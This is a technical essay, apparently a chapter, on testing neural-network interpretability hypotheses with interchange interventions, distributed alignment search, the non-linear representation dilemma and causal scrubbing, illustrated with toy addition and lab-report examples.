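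However, this pair of inputs separates only the models in the table. *X* and *Y* both rise by 3 from the base to the source, so the answer is the same whichever of them the swap carries over. If the location held *X* + *Z*, the prediction would be 11 + 2 = 13, the same as for *Y* + *Z*. If it held *Y* alone, the prediction would be 9, the same as for *X* alone. The source 2 + 4 + 7 is better, because the three numbers then rise by 1, 2 and 4, and every combination of these gives a different total. The predictions are 7, 8 and 10 for *X*, *Y* and *Z* alone, 9 for *X* + *Y*, 11 for *X* + *Z*, 12 for *Y* + *Z* and 13 for the full sum.

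The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues illustrates the method with the base input 1, 2, 3 and the source input 4, 5, 6. Each source number is 3 higher than its base counterpart, so all three ways of adding two numbers first predict 12 after the swap. This does not weaken the paper's argument, which requires the prediction to hold for every possible pair of inputs. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, which a computer can work through. A language model that reads ordinary prose has too many possible inputs for this, so a tester can try only a sample of pairs. Each success is then "a piece of evidence", in the words of the Stanford AI Lab, and its strength depends on what rival causal models would have predicted.

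The model in which *P* is the full sum is what Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model. It passes wherever the location carries everything the output depends on, and it leaves the network a black box. It always predicts the source's answer. If a more interesting hypothesis also predicts that answer, a successful swap can't distinguish it from the claim that the location already holds the result. The prediction of 12 is useful partly because it differs from both 6 and 16.

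### Deviant rivals and the pairs that expose them

The tester can treat a deviant route as another rival to the hypothesis under test, just like adding *Y* and *Z* first, though that order isn't itself deviant. The tester has to write the deviant route down as a causal model and find a base and a source for which it predicts something different from the good model. Otherwise, passing the test gives no evidence against the deviant route.

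In the lab-report example, the good model answers from *S*, the combined result of the two tests. The word "urgent" can interfere in at least two ways. It may affect the state, as in the original network, whose state *Z* is also 1 whenever the word occurs. Or the network may compute *S* correctly but then answer "infected" when *S* is 1 or the word occurs. These two faulty models give the same answer as each other for each of the eight possible reports.

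| Base | Source | Good model | Word acts through the state | Word acts around the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | infected | infected | infected |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, "urgent" | not infected | infected | not infected |
| 1, 0, "urgent" | 0, 0 | not infected | not infected | infected |

The pair in the first row varies only the evidence, and all three models give the same answer for it. The same is true of all sixteen pairs formed from the four ordinary reports. Even if a network passed every one of those swaps, the result would not favor good reasoning over either fault.

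In the second row, the test results stay the same and only the source contains the word. If the answer changes, the word must have affected the state that the tester moved. In the third row, the word is in the base, where it can still affect the answer after the tester has replaced the state. More generally, a tester can find useful pairs by running all the rival models on many candidates and keeping the pairs on which the models disagree. This takes very little compute because the rival models are so small.

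A tester who suspects the word "urgent" can find the fault without a swap, by giving the network an urgent report with one negative result and seeing it answer "infected". The swap shows where in the computation the word affects the answer. As with Chet and the name on the application, it is harder to think of testing the word in the first place.

Even without the word, the lab report has another weakness as a test. In the good model the answer repeats *S*, just as the output repeats the full sum in the trivial model, so any state late enough to hold the finished verdict can be mistaken for *S*. A tester can do better by looking for the state that holds *R*1 alone. If the base has results 0 and 1 and the source has 1 and 0, the network answers "not infected" to both. Swapping in only *R*1 from the source gives the network two positive results, so it should answer "infected". Swapping in a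 state that held the finished verdict would leave the answer at "not infected".

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, build pairs of this kind for real language models. They ask how a model remembers which things in a text belong together. The base says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The source says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. They then swap the state at the last word of the text, just before the model looks up the answer, and compare three hypotheses about what it holds:

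- If it holds a position in the list, the source's value is "second", and the second item in the base is jam.
- If it holds the name in the question, the value is "Ann", and in the base Ann loves ale.
- If it holds a pointer to the item itself, the value points to pie.

Without a swap the answer is tea, so all four outcomes differ. Earlier researchers had found strong evidence for the position hypothesis, but only on lists of two or three entries. With twenty entries, position alone determined the answer near the ends of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the other two mechanisms mattered more. So a hypothesis can pass on simple inputs because those inputs don't reveal the other mechanisms.

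Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that pie is also the source's own answer in these pairs, so the swap can't distinguish a pointer to pie from the finished answer "pie". They needed a further experiment to separate the two.

Because different sources test for different things, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate variables in networks, fixes in advance which source goes with which base. Some sources change the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, others change the symbols that label them, and others change the meaning of the text.

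In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) measure how much a tester can miss by varying only the evidence given to an image classifier. Each image shows three handwritten digits. The first digit determines which of the other two counts, and the network must say whether that one is 5 or more. In the training images, high digits were always close to red and low digits close to green. Networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers changed single digits so that colour and shape could give different answers, the networks disagreed with the correct, shape-based answer 26% of the time, because they had learned to read the colour. More images of the original kind would not have revealed this, since colour and shape give the same answer on all of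 them. When one digit in ten had a random colour during training, the error rate after the same edits fell to 3%.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also automate the search for tests that distinguish between causal models. Their procedure starts with a set of candidate models and repeatedly runs an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results, discarding those that predict wrongly. It stops when the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every allowed intervention up to a chosen size. This took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. If the true model is among the original candidates, the remaining ones are guaranteed to match the network on every allowed intervention up to that size, including those that were not run.

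The guarantee fails if the true model is not among the candidates. In three of the networks, the first digit acted through a separate route that bypassed the unit on which every candidate relied. Setting that unit changed nothing, although all the candidates predicted that it would. Because they agreed, nothing in the procedure called for checking this prediction, and when larger interventions were allowed, 97% of runs ended in a worthless guarantee. Twenty extra interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of these failures. I think a tester should therefore use both kinds of pair, because pairs chosen for disagreement distinguish the listed candidates efficiently, but only random pairs have a chance of revealing a model missing from the list.

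### Why the values come from real inputs

An experimenter could write any numbers into a location. The Stanford AI Lab lists some common choices, such as replacing the activations with zeros or adding noise to them. If zeros at the location ruin the sum, then the location matters. But this doesn't tell us what value of *P* the zeros stand for, and without that value we can't get a prediction from the high-level model. The network may encode a sum of 9 as any list of numbers, and a list of zeros need not mean a sum of 0.

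Activations from a real input do not have this problem. If the location holds *X* + *Y*, then the activation there on the input 4 + 5 + 7 stands for 9. To construct the translation, Geiger and colleagues label each state with the value that the high-level variable has on the same input, and leave states that no input produces unlabeled. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to allow only values that arise in the model.

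The abstraction fails if two inputs produce the same network state but give the high-level variable different values. This happens in the lab-report network, whose state is 1 both for two positive results and for an urgent report with two negative ones, so no translation from *Z* to *S* can be right for both. The conflict appears only if the tester includes urgent reports among the inputs. On ordinary reports alone, the network satisfies the matching condition perfectly. A claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the range of inputs.

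Each part of the mixed state comes from a run on a real input, but the combination may be one that no input would produce. The network may then behave in a way it never normally does.

### What one variable leaves untested

Even if every swap of *P* succeeds in the addition network, the high-level model is not yet an abstraction of the network by the standard in the 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues. Their version of the model has a second intermediate variable, which carries *Z* to the final addition. The tester must also find a location for this variable and show that swaps there succeed.

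A swap copies the value of *P* from the source run and checks only the final answer, so it doesn't test how the network computed *P* from *X* and *Y*. A network that had memorised the sums of all hundred pairs of digits would pass as easily as one that adds. A right answer also doesn't show how the network got there from *P*.

Both gaps matter for deviance. Imagine we could run swaps on the man who spilled his tea. Let *V* be his belief that he sees Sylvia, *T* the spill, and *K* his belief that his leg hurts. A careless tester writes a model with only *V* and *K*, in which *V* causes *K*. If the tester moves *V* from a source in which the man sees Sylvia to a base in which he does not, the man spills his tea and *K* changes as predicted. The model passes the test because *T* is among the things it ignores.

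If the tester adds *T* to the model, a double intervention can show that *V* affects *K* only through *T*. The tester swaps in the source value of *V* while holding *T* at its base value. *K* doesn't change, so *V* fails McCain's test for a direct cause, applied here with values from real runs.

Geiger and colleagues use combined swaps on their hand-built network. It has 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources, one for each intermediate variable. They checked every combination by computer, and the network matched the algorithm in all of them. Neither variable in that network acts through the other, so the double swaps test how the network combines them. Where one variable is supposed to act through another, the tester can also swap the first and read the value of the second. The matching condition requires this because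 it covers all the high-level variables, but the usual score compares only the outputs.

Adding a variable splits one untested link into two shorter ones. A tester who includes *T* learns that the tea is a causal step between Sylvia and the pain, but still has to find out how the sight of her made him drop the cup.

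## Finding the variables inside the network: how free may the search be?

Researchers have to search a trained network for the activations that stand for *S* or *P*, but a search with enough freedom will find a location that passes the test no matter what the network is doing. The strength of a pass as evidence therefore depends on how they found the alignment map.

### Why a variable rarely has a neuron to itself

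The simplest search looks for a neuron, or a group of neurons, whose swap has the predicted effect. This often fails even when the network does carry out the algorithm, because training tends to spread several variables over the same neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can happen in a network with two neurons. The network detects whether two inputs are both 1, which is what good reasoning about the lab report requires, so the inputs can stand for the test results:

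*H*1 = 0.94 *R*1 − 0.34 *R*2

*H*2 = 0.34 *R*1 + 0.94 *R*2

It answers "infected" when *H*1 + *H*2 is above 1.8.

| *R*1, *R*2 | *H*1 | *H*2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not infected |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | not infected |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | not infected |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | infected |

If *H*1 held *R*1, moving it from the source 1, 1 to the base 0, 1 would give the network two positive results. But after the swap the neurons hold 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, and the network still answers "not infected". Swapping *H*2 instead also fails. Another pair can pass the test by luck. With the same base and the source 1, 0, swapping *H*1 gives 0.94 and 0.94, and the answer changes as predicted.

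The two results are still separate in this network. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the neurons' activations are *R*1 and *R*2 rotated by 20°. Raising *R*1 from 0 to 1 always adds 0.94 to *H*1 and 0.34 to *H*2. Making this change to the base gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28, the same as for two positive results, and the network outputs "infected". *R*1 therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of the two activations rather than to either neuron.

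### Learning a subspace

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions by training. The tester picks a layer with *d* activations and decides how many dimensions, *k*, the variable may take up. Let *h*ᵇ be the state of that layer on the base and *h*ˢ its state on the source. Let *W* be a matrix whose *k* columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. All the combinations of these directions form a subspace. The swap, as *PLOT* writes it, produces the new state

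*h* = *h*ᵇ + *W W*ᵀ(*h*ˢ − *h*ᵇ).

Swapping the whole layer would change its activations by *h*ˢ − *h*ᵇ. Multiplying this difference by *W*ᵀ keeps only the part that lies in the subspace, as *k* numbers, and multiplying by *W* turns these into a change to the *d* activations. Everything perpendicular to the subspace keeps its base value. In the two-neuron network, *k* is 1 and *W* is the single column (0.94, 0.34).

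DAS starts from an arbitrary *W* and improves it with many pairs of inputs:

1. The high-level model makes the swap and gives an answer, *y*.
2. The network makes the swap with the current *W* and assigns some probability *p* to *y*.
3. The loss is −log *p*, which is 0 when the network is certain of *y* and grows as *p* falls. The training adjusts *W* to reduce the sum of these losses.

The network's own weights stay fixed during training. But the test measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the high-level model predicts, and the training optimises nearly the same quantity. The loss does not depend on whether the network uses the subspace when it runs normally, so even a search this restricted can find a spurious alignment.

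The tester must also choose which layers and text positions to search, because this training does not settle that and each one needs its own search. Geiger, Wu and colleagues searched only the position that the language model BERT uses for its final classification, because a matrix covering all positions would have been too large. *PLOT* first shortlists promising locations by comparing the effects of swaps that take less computation. On a multiple-choice task, this made DAS about 20 times faster with similar accuracy.

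The number of dimensions swapped, *k*, also matters. If *k* is too small, the swap may leave part of the variable behind, and if *k* equals *d*, it moves the whole state. With plain DAS, researchers have to search for a good value by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) instead adds a mask, learned during training, of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each dimension to take from the source.

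With so many choices, the best score on the pairs used for the search will overstate the fit. *PLOT* uses one set of pairs to fit the candidates, a second to choose among them, and a third only for the final score.

DAS can find structure that a search over neurons misses. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained small networks to say whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Their high-level model is the circuit with *B*1 and *B*2, which evaluates each pair and then compares the two results. Guessing gives an IIA of 50%. A direct search over groups of neurons found an alignment that reached 60% at best, while DAS reached 100% in the first layer. These figures are the best of three runs and were scored on the training pairs, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it.

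A second experiment shows that a perfect score can mislead. BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for the variable "the first word entails the second", again with an IIA of 100%. A further search inside this subspace then found the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 98%. Geiger, Wu and colleagues conclude that the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The swap worked because it moved both words, and the network computed the relation from them later. In the lab report, a subspace that stored only *R*1 and *R*2 would likewise pass every swap for *S*, although the network had not yet computed any conclusion from them. In the networks that compared objects, the same search inside the subspace found for "the first pair is equal" did no better than guessing,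 so those networks passed this further check.

### From neurons to unrestricted maps

DAS uses a rotation, but other maps are possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives the general form. A function *A* turns the state *h* into a new list of numbers, *z* = *A*(*h*), with one block for each variable and one for activity that does not affect behaviour. *A* must be invertible so that no information is lost. The tester swaps a block, then applies the inverse of *A* to convert the result back to activations.

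The table ranks four classes of map by freedom, for a layer of 768 activations and a variable that takes up 256 dimensions.

| Class of map | What the search may choose | Adjustable numbers that affect the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron-aligned | Which neurons to swap | None, only a finite choice |
| Rotation | Which subspace to swap | 131,072 |
| Invertible linear | Which subspace to swap and, separately, which to keep | 262,144 |
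| Non-linear invertible | Any curved or piecewise recoding of the state | No limit |

With a rotation, the swap always keeps whatever is perpendicular to the swapped subspace. If a network stores two variables along directions that are 60° apart, no rotation can change one and leave the other untouched, but a general linear map can. Allowing general linear maps doubles the number of free parameters that determine the swap, because the search then chooses both the subspace to swap and the subspace to keep.

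Non-linear maps allow a different kind of freedom, as a small example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows. They compare the circuit containing *B*1 and *B*2 with a second circuit that produces the same outputs in another way. In the second circuit, *D*1 represents whether *A*1 and *A*2 agree, but nothing depends on *D*1. *D*2 computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and *C* copies it.

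We can redescribe the second circuit by calling *D*1 "*B*1" and defining "*B*2" to be 1 when *D*1 and *D*2 agree. "*B*2" then indicates whether *A*3 and *A*4 agree, and *C* is 1 exactly when "*B*1" and "*B*2" agree. Under this description, the circuit is the two-step algorithm, and it also passes swaps. If the tester replaces "*B*1" and keeps "*B*2", the map has to compute *D*2 from the two. The result is the two-step algorithm's answer, which the circuit then copies, so the last step of the reasoning happens in the map and not in the circuit.

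### A theorem that lets every network pass

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a map of this kind nearly always exists. If the map at each layer may be any invertible function, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, as far as swaps with values from real inputs can tell. The proof makes five assumptions:

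- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own place in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

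These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers (the usual design of language models) before training, if the arithmetic is exact. In a small trained network, they checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same state. The third condition can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but it seldom seems to.

A small version of the lab report shows how the proof works. Suppose the word "urgent" can appear only when both results are positive, which leaves five possible reports. The good model and the deviant model in which the word affects the answer without going through *S* both give the right answer for all five. But their predictions differ when the value of *S* in the urgent report is replaced with its value from the report 0, 0. The good model then predicts "not infected", while the deviant model predicts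 "infected".

With an unrestricted map, a tester can get either result from the same network:

1. Number the reports from 1 to 5, and let the map give each report's state a code that repeats its number: 1, 1 for the first, 2, 2 for the second, and so on. The first half of the code identifies the report, so it determines *S* and can stand for it.
2. Let 0, 0 be report 1 and the urgent report be report 5. Swapping the first half of the code produces 1, 5, which no report has.
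3. The map must translate 1, 5 back into some state of the network. Since no report produces that code, the tester is free to choose the state. A state that leads to "not infected" makes the network pass for the good model, and one that leads to "infected" makes it pass for the deviant model.

There are only 20 mixed codes, and the tester can fill in all of them to suit either model. The full proof does this layer by layer for infinitely many inputs. A tiny change to a state leaves the answer the same, so each answer has a continuous region of states, far more than the swaps can use up.

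Under an unrestricted map, passing requires the layer to preserve the input and the later layers to be able to produce each answer, but how the network normally gets from the input to an answer makes no difference. The same network passes when tested against a causal model in which the answer follows from the test results and against one in which a stray word overrules them. A pass therefore gives no reason to think that the answer rests on the evidence in the right way.

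However, when base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the network gives its ordinary answer whichever map is used. The theorem therefore covers only algorithms that agree with the network's ordinary answers, which is why it requires the network to solve the task.

### What trained maps achieved

The theorem establishes that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained neuron-aligned maps, linear maps of the kind DAS uses, and non-linear maps built from reversible networks, whose steps can be undone exactly. They scored all of them on swaps held out from training.

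The first experiment repeated the task of comparing two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the IIA for the two-step model fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the two verdicts are available early in the network but not late. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the verdicts were available. The most complex map still reached an IIA of more than 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

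They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger of the four models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained models of all four sizes. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training began. The linear map's score rose roughly as the model's ability improved.

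In one case, training did not find the map that the proof guarantees. For a model of the object task that stores the first object and leaves all the computation to the last step, even the non-linear maps stayed near 50%. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps scored above 99% on those swaps, but with the full 1.28 million it could not get past 55% even on its training data. Sutter and colleagues think the maps were too small to represent the function the proof describes. So a flexible map of practical size won't make every proposed model pass the test, but it still lets far too many pass.

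The experiment that bears most directly on deviance used three pairs of objects. Let *E*1, *E*2 and *E*3 each be true when the two objects in the corresponding pair are equal. The task is to compute "(*E*1 and *E*2) or (*E*2 and *E*3)", which is logically equivalent to "*E*2 and (*E*1 or *E*3)". Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to follow the first formula step by step and others to follow the second, then tested each network for both algorithms.

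| Network trained to follow | Map | IIA for its own formula | IIA for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formula | Linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| First formula | Non-linear | about 100% | nearly 100% |
| Second formula | Linear | about 100% | about 65% |
| Second formula | Non-linear | about 100% | about 100% |

Here there is a fact about which steps the training instilled. The linear map recovered it, and the non-linear map lost it.

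### Restricting the map or demanding new inputs

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. One argument for this is that each layer of a network begins by multiplying its input by weights, so later layers can easily use whatever is linearly encoded. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* uses only linear maps because a successful alignment is weaker evidence when the map is non-linear. The experiment with the two formulas supports this choice.

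The restriction to linear maps does not follow from the theory of causal abstraction. It adds an assumption about how networks encode information, and a test that presupposes this assumption can't also establish it. Sutter and colleagues admit that their results incline them towards the linear view but that they can't formally say why. Linear maps can also mislead, since some scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on random networks that only guessed. DAS did not raise the IIA in small networks, but it did once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a larger layer has more accidental structure to search.

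Researchers had much the same dispute about probes. A powerful probe can learn the task itself, so its success is little evidence about the network. Researchers proposed controls for memorisation, penalties for complexity and measures of description length, but according to Sutter and colleagues, they never settled the dispute.

Another reply is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. A map that amounts to a table of answers should fail where the table has no entry. In the experiments with Pythia, the held-out sentences reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing the maps, no map worked on the untrained model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. The test inputs therefore have to differ from the training inputs in whatever way would make a lookup table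 fail.

This is a good way to tell a trained network from an untrained one, but it is less useful for telling good reasoning from bad within a trained network. In the experiment with the two formulas, the objects were random lists of numbers, so the held-out swaps used objects that the map had not been trained on. The non-linear maps still passed the test for the wrong formula. A trained network may organise its states well enough for a map to learn a general rule for imitating another algorithm.

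### Accepting the theorem

Geiger, Harding and Icard draw a different lesson, starting from the question of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if an invertible map from some permitted class can redescribe the system so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the redescribed system. Whether a system implements an algorithm therefore depends on which maps are permitted. If any invertible map is permitted, every network implements every algorithm for its task, given the assumptions of the theorem, and they are inclined to accept this.

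Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem earlier in philosophy. They argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, then almost any physical system implements almost any computation. David Chalmers answered that the parts of the system must also stand in the right causal relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as a stronger form of the old argument, because its maps also respect causal relations.

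They can accept the result because they think of causal explanation in terms of control. A map that makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts lets an experimenter control the network perfectly in the algorithm's terms, one variable at a time. That would arguably be enough if we cared only about a fixed set of inputs to a fixed network. But we usually want to know what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training, or on a task that nobody has fully defined. Suppose a child can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If she does it by judging each pair and comparing the verdicts, she should be able to do the same with arrows once she can tell up from down. An algorithm explains her success only if it supports predictions like this one. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that for an algorithm to support such predictions about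 a network, the network must encode it in "vehicles native to how the system works".

This mostly moves the triviality into the claim that the network implements the good algorithm. That claim becomes very weak, since it can be true of a network that also implements a deviant algorithm. The test must therefore rely on the stronger claim that the good algorithm explains the network's answers. In the example of the five lab reports, relying on the stronger claim gives the right verdict. The table of 20 codes has no entry for an urgent report with a negative result. For such a report, the good model predicts "not infected" and the deviant network answers "infected", so the good model does not explain how the network works. But the tester learns this from the network's ordinary answer to a sixth report, without needing a swap.

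We can't choose between the two formulas by predicting answers, because they agree on every input. Further training might distinguish them, if a network that follows one adapts differently from a network that follows the other. Otherwise the choice depends on what "native" means, which Geiger, Harding and Icard do not define. They expect the right restriction on maps to vary with the kind of system and the task. Accurate prediction also doesn't rule out deviance. Joe runs when he believes he is late, so it is easy to predict that he will believe he is running, but his lateness is not his reason for that belief.

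Geiger, Harding and Icard's view of representation raises a related difficulty. They hold that an inner state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. In the lab-report network, the state *Z* seems to misrepresent the test results when "urgent" switches it on, but we can call this an error only if we prefer the model with *S*, which fits the network less well. The model with *Z* fits perfectly, and nothing has gone wrong under that model. They suggest grounds for preferring the model with *S*, such as simplicity or a tendency of the larger system to correct the mistake, but none of these grounds comes from the swaps.

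### What a purely linear rule would miss

Allowing only linear maps would reject some networks that do carry out the algorithm. The clearest case, described by Geiger, Harding and Icard, comes from Csordás and colleagues. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. Some of these networks stored the symbols in layers like an onion's, with a vector's direction encoding the symbol and its length encoding the position. When a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no linear subspace holds only "the second symbol". Linear swaps therefore fail even though the network remembers the whole sequence.

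Other examples are weaker evidence that the search needs non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, but a circle lies in a plane, and a linear map is enough to isolate a plane and swap its contents. A language model trained on the board game Othello at first seemed to encode the board non-linearly, though later work disputed this. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map. A search restricted to linear maps may therefore miss few variables in language models, but its failure does not show that a variable is absent or that the network reached its answer by a deviant route.

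### What to report about the map

Since no class of map is right for every network, a tester should try several and report each one's score and number of adjustable parameters. A high score with a rotation is better evidence than one that appears only with an eight-layer non-linear map. The tester should also report how many layers, positions and subspace sizes they tried, and which input pairs they used to choose among them. Finally, they should explain how the final test inputs were new, because "held out" can mean anything from a reshuffled sentence to a name that never occurred in training.

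Two controls require little more than repeating the search. The first repeats it on a copy of the network with random weights, where any score above chance comes from the map or from accidental structure. The second repeats it for each rival model, including the deviant ones, with the same class of map and the same number of swaps. In the experiment with the two formulas, this second control showed that the non-linear map's perfect score was uninformative.

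## Causal scrubbing: replacing everything the hypothesis calls irrelevant

A swap changes one part of the network and leaves everything else as it was on the base input. If the answer also depends on something missing from the high-level model, that influence remains, and the tester notices it only with a well-chosen pair of inputs. In causal scrubbing, the tester replaces at once everything that should be replaceable if the hypothesis is true, then checks whether the network still performs as well as before. This resembles McCain's third condition, that a person's reasons would sustain her belief without its other direct causes, except that scrubbing gives those other causes random values instead of setting them to 0.

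Lawrence Chan and colleagues developed the method at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph of the reasoning, and a mapping from each variable in the reasoning to the part of the network that represents it. The mapping implies that if *S* has the same value on two inputs, their activations in the part representing *S* should be interchangeable, but it does not specify which activations mean that *S* is 1.

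Under the hypothesis, the replacement for an activation that stands for a variable can therefore come from any input on which the variable has the same value, and the replacement for an irrelevant activation can come from any input.

Redwood's researchers prefer replacing irrelevant activations with ones from other inputs to setting them to zero, because the network usually still needs a component that the hypothesis calls irrelevant. Later layers may need its activations to stay in their usual range, even if they carry no useful information about the particular input. Setting activations to zero can also hide a component's importance. If a backup component compensates whenever the first one outputs zero, performance holds up, whereas an activation from a different input would give later layers the wrong information.

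### A run by hand

Suppose lab reports include the word "urgent" exactly when both tests are positive. There are then four possible reports, which we assume are equally common: 0, 0; 0, 1; 1, 0; and 1, 1 with "urgent". The network answers "infected" if both results are positive or the word occurs, so it gets all four right. According to the hypothesis, *R*1 and *R*2 determine *S*, *S* determines the answer, and the word is irrelevant.

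The tester picks the report 0, 1, for which the right answer is "not infected", and works back from the answer:

1. The answer depends on *S*, which is 0 on this report. The tester draws at random from the reports on which *S* is 0 and gets 1, 0.
2. *S* depends on *R*1 and *R*2, which are now 1 and 0. For *R*1, the tester draws a report with a positive first result, gets the urgent one, and takes only the activation for *R*1 from it. For *R*2, the tester draws a report with a negative second result and gets 0, 0.
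3. The word is supposed to be irrelevant, so the tester draws from all four reports, gets the urgent one again, and takes its activation for the word.
4. The network computes its answer from a positive result, a negative result and "urgent". It answers "infected", which is wrong.

The scrubbed network gives a wrong answer only when the starting report has a negative result and step 3 draws the urgent report for the word. These events have probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, so the network is wrong in 3/16 of runs.

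The usual score, the share of loss recovered, compares the scrubbed network with two benchmarks. Let *L* be the loss of the original network, *L*ₛ its loss after scrubbing, and *L*ᵣ the loss when the tester shuffles the correct answers among the inputs, so that they no longer have anything to do with the network's outputs. Then

share of loss recovered = (*L*ᵣ − *L*ₛ) / (*L*ᵣ − *L*) × 100%.

A score of 100% means the network performs as well as it did before scrubbing, and 0% means it performs as badly as if its outputs were unrelated to the correct answers. The score can also fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

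If we use the error rate as the loss, *L* is 0 in the example. *L*ᵣ is 3/8, because a quarter of the network's answers and a quarter of the shuffled ones are "infected", and they match only by chance. The score is therefore 50%. Two other networks that also answer all four reports correctly get different scores under the same hypothesis:

| What the network answers from | Error rate after scrubbing | Share of loss recovered |
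|---|---|---|
| The test results alone | 0 | 100% |
| The test results or the word | 3/16 | 50% |
| The word alone | 3/8 | 0% |

Scrubbing lowers the score whether the word acts through the state or around it, because the random word affects both routes. With swaps, the two faults needed different pairs of inputs. Scrubbing also replaces everything the hypothesis calls irrelevant, so the tester doesn't have to suspect the word in advance, as they would with a list of rival models. But the word must occur in some of the reports that the tester draws from.

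### Brackets and repeated names

Redwood's researchers first tried the method on a small network that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. In a balanced string, every closing bracket matches an earlier opening bracket, and none are left open. The network has attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. The hypothesis was that two of these heads check that the string has as many opening as closing brackets and starts with an opening bracket, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens.

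In this form, the hypothesis recovered 93% of the loss. The researchers at Redwood Research then added claims about how the heads obtain their information. The recovered loss fell to 88% with a detailed account of the first two heads, 84% with a detailed account of the third, and 72% with both. A single run of the full hypothesis could combine activations from 51 different strings. The researchers concluded that they had missed some routes or had not described exactly what the heads detect.

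The 72% score does not show that the scrubbed network had a higher loss than a constant guess would have had. The loss was almost 0 for the original network, 1.22 after scrubbing and 4.30 with shuffled answers. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a network that gave that probability for every string would have had a loss of about 0.57. The scrubbed network's answers still depended on the input, but it did worse than this because it still assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

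The second experiment concerned a language model with only two layers. When an unusual name occurs twice in a text, such a model can complete it the second time by finding its first part earlier in the text and copying what followed. Researchers call this induction. Redwood's first hypothesis made three claims about the heads that do it:

- What they copy comes directly from the piece of text at the earlier place.
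- They find that place through a first-layer head that records which piece came just before it.
- What they search for comes directly from the current piece of text.

When the researchers tested them separately, these claims recovered 90%, 79% and 51%, where 0% meant the performance with the heads reading an unrelated text rather than with shuffled answers. When they tested all three claims together, the score fell to 35%. They then revised the hypothesis to let the heads match three consecutive pieces instead of one and use more of the first layer's output, and Redwood Research reports that this version recovered 86%. The original hypothesis sounds complete, and a tester who had checked only its first claim might have accepted it.

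### Errors that cancel

The hypothesis about the lab report can also get a perfect score when it is false. Suppose that one report in ten contains "urgent", whatever the test results, and that the four pairs of results are equally common. The network that answers from the results or the word is now wrong on every urgent report with at least one negative result, which is 7.5% of all reports. In the scrubbed network, the word comes from a random report, so the network is wrong on one in ten of the reports with at least one negative result, which is also 7.5% of all reports. The share of loss recovered is therefore 100%, even though the network uses a word that is irrelevant under the hypothesis.

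Scrubbing has moved the errors from one group of reports to another. Among reports with a negative result, the network used to answer all the ordinary ones correctly and all the urgent ones incorrectly. It now gets both kinds wrong 10% of the time. The average doesn't change because the word never helped the network answer correctly. Scrubbing a side route therefore reliably lowers the average score only when that route helps the network perform well on the inputs tested.

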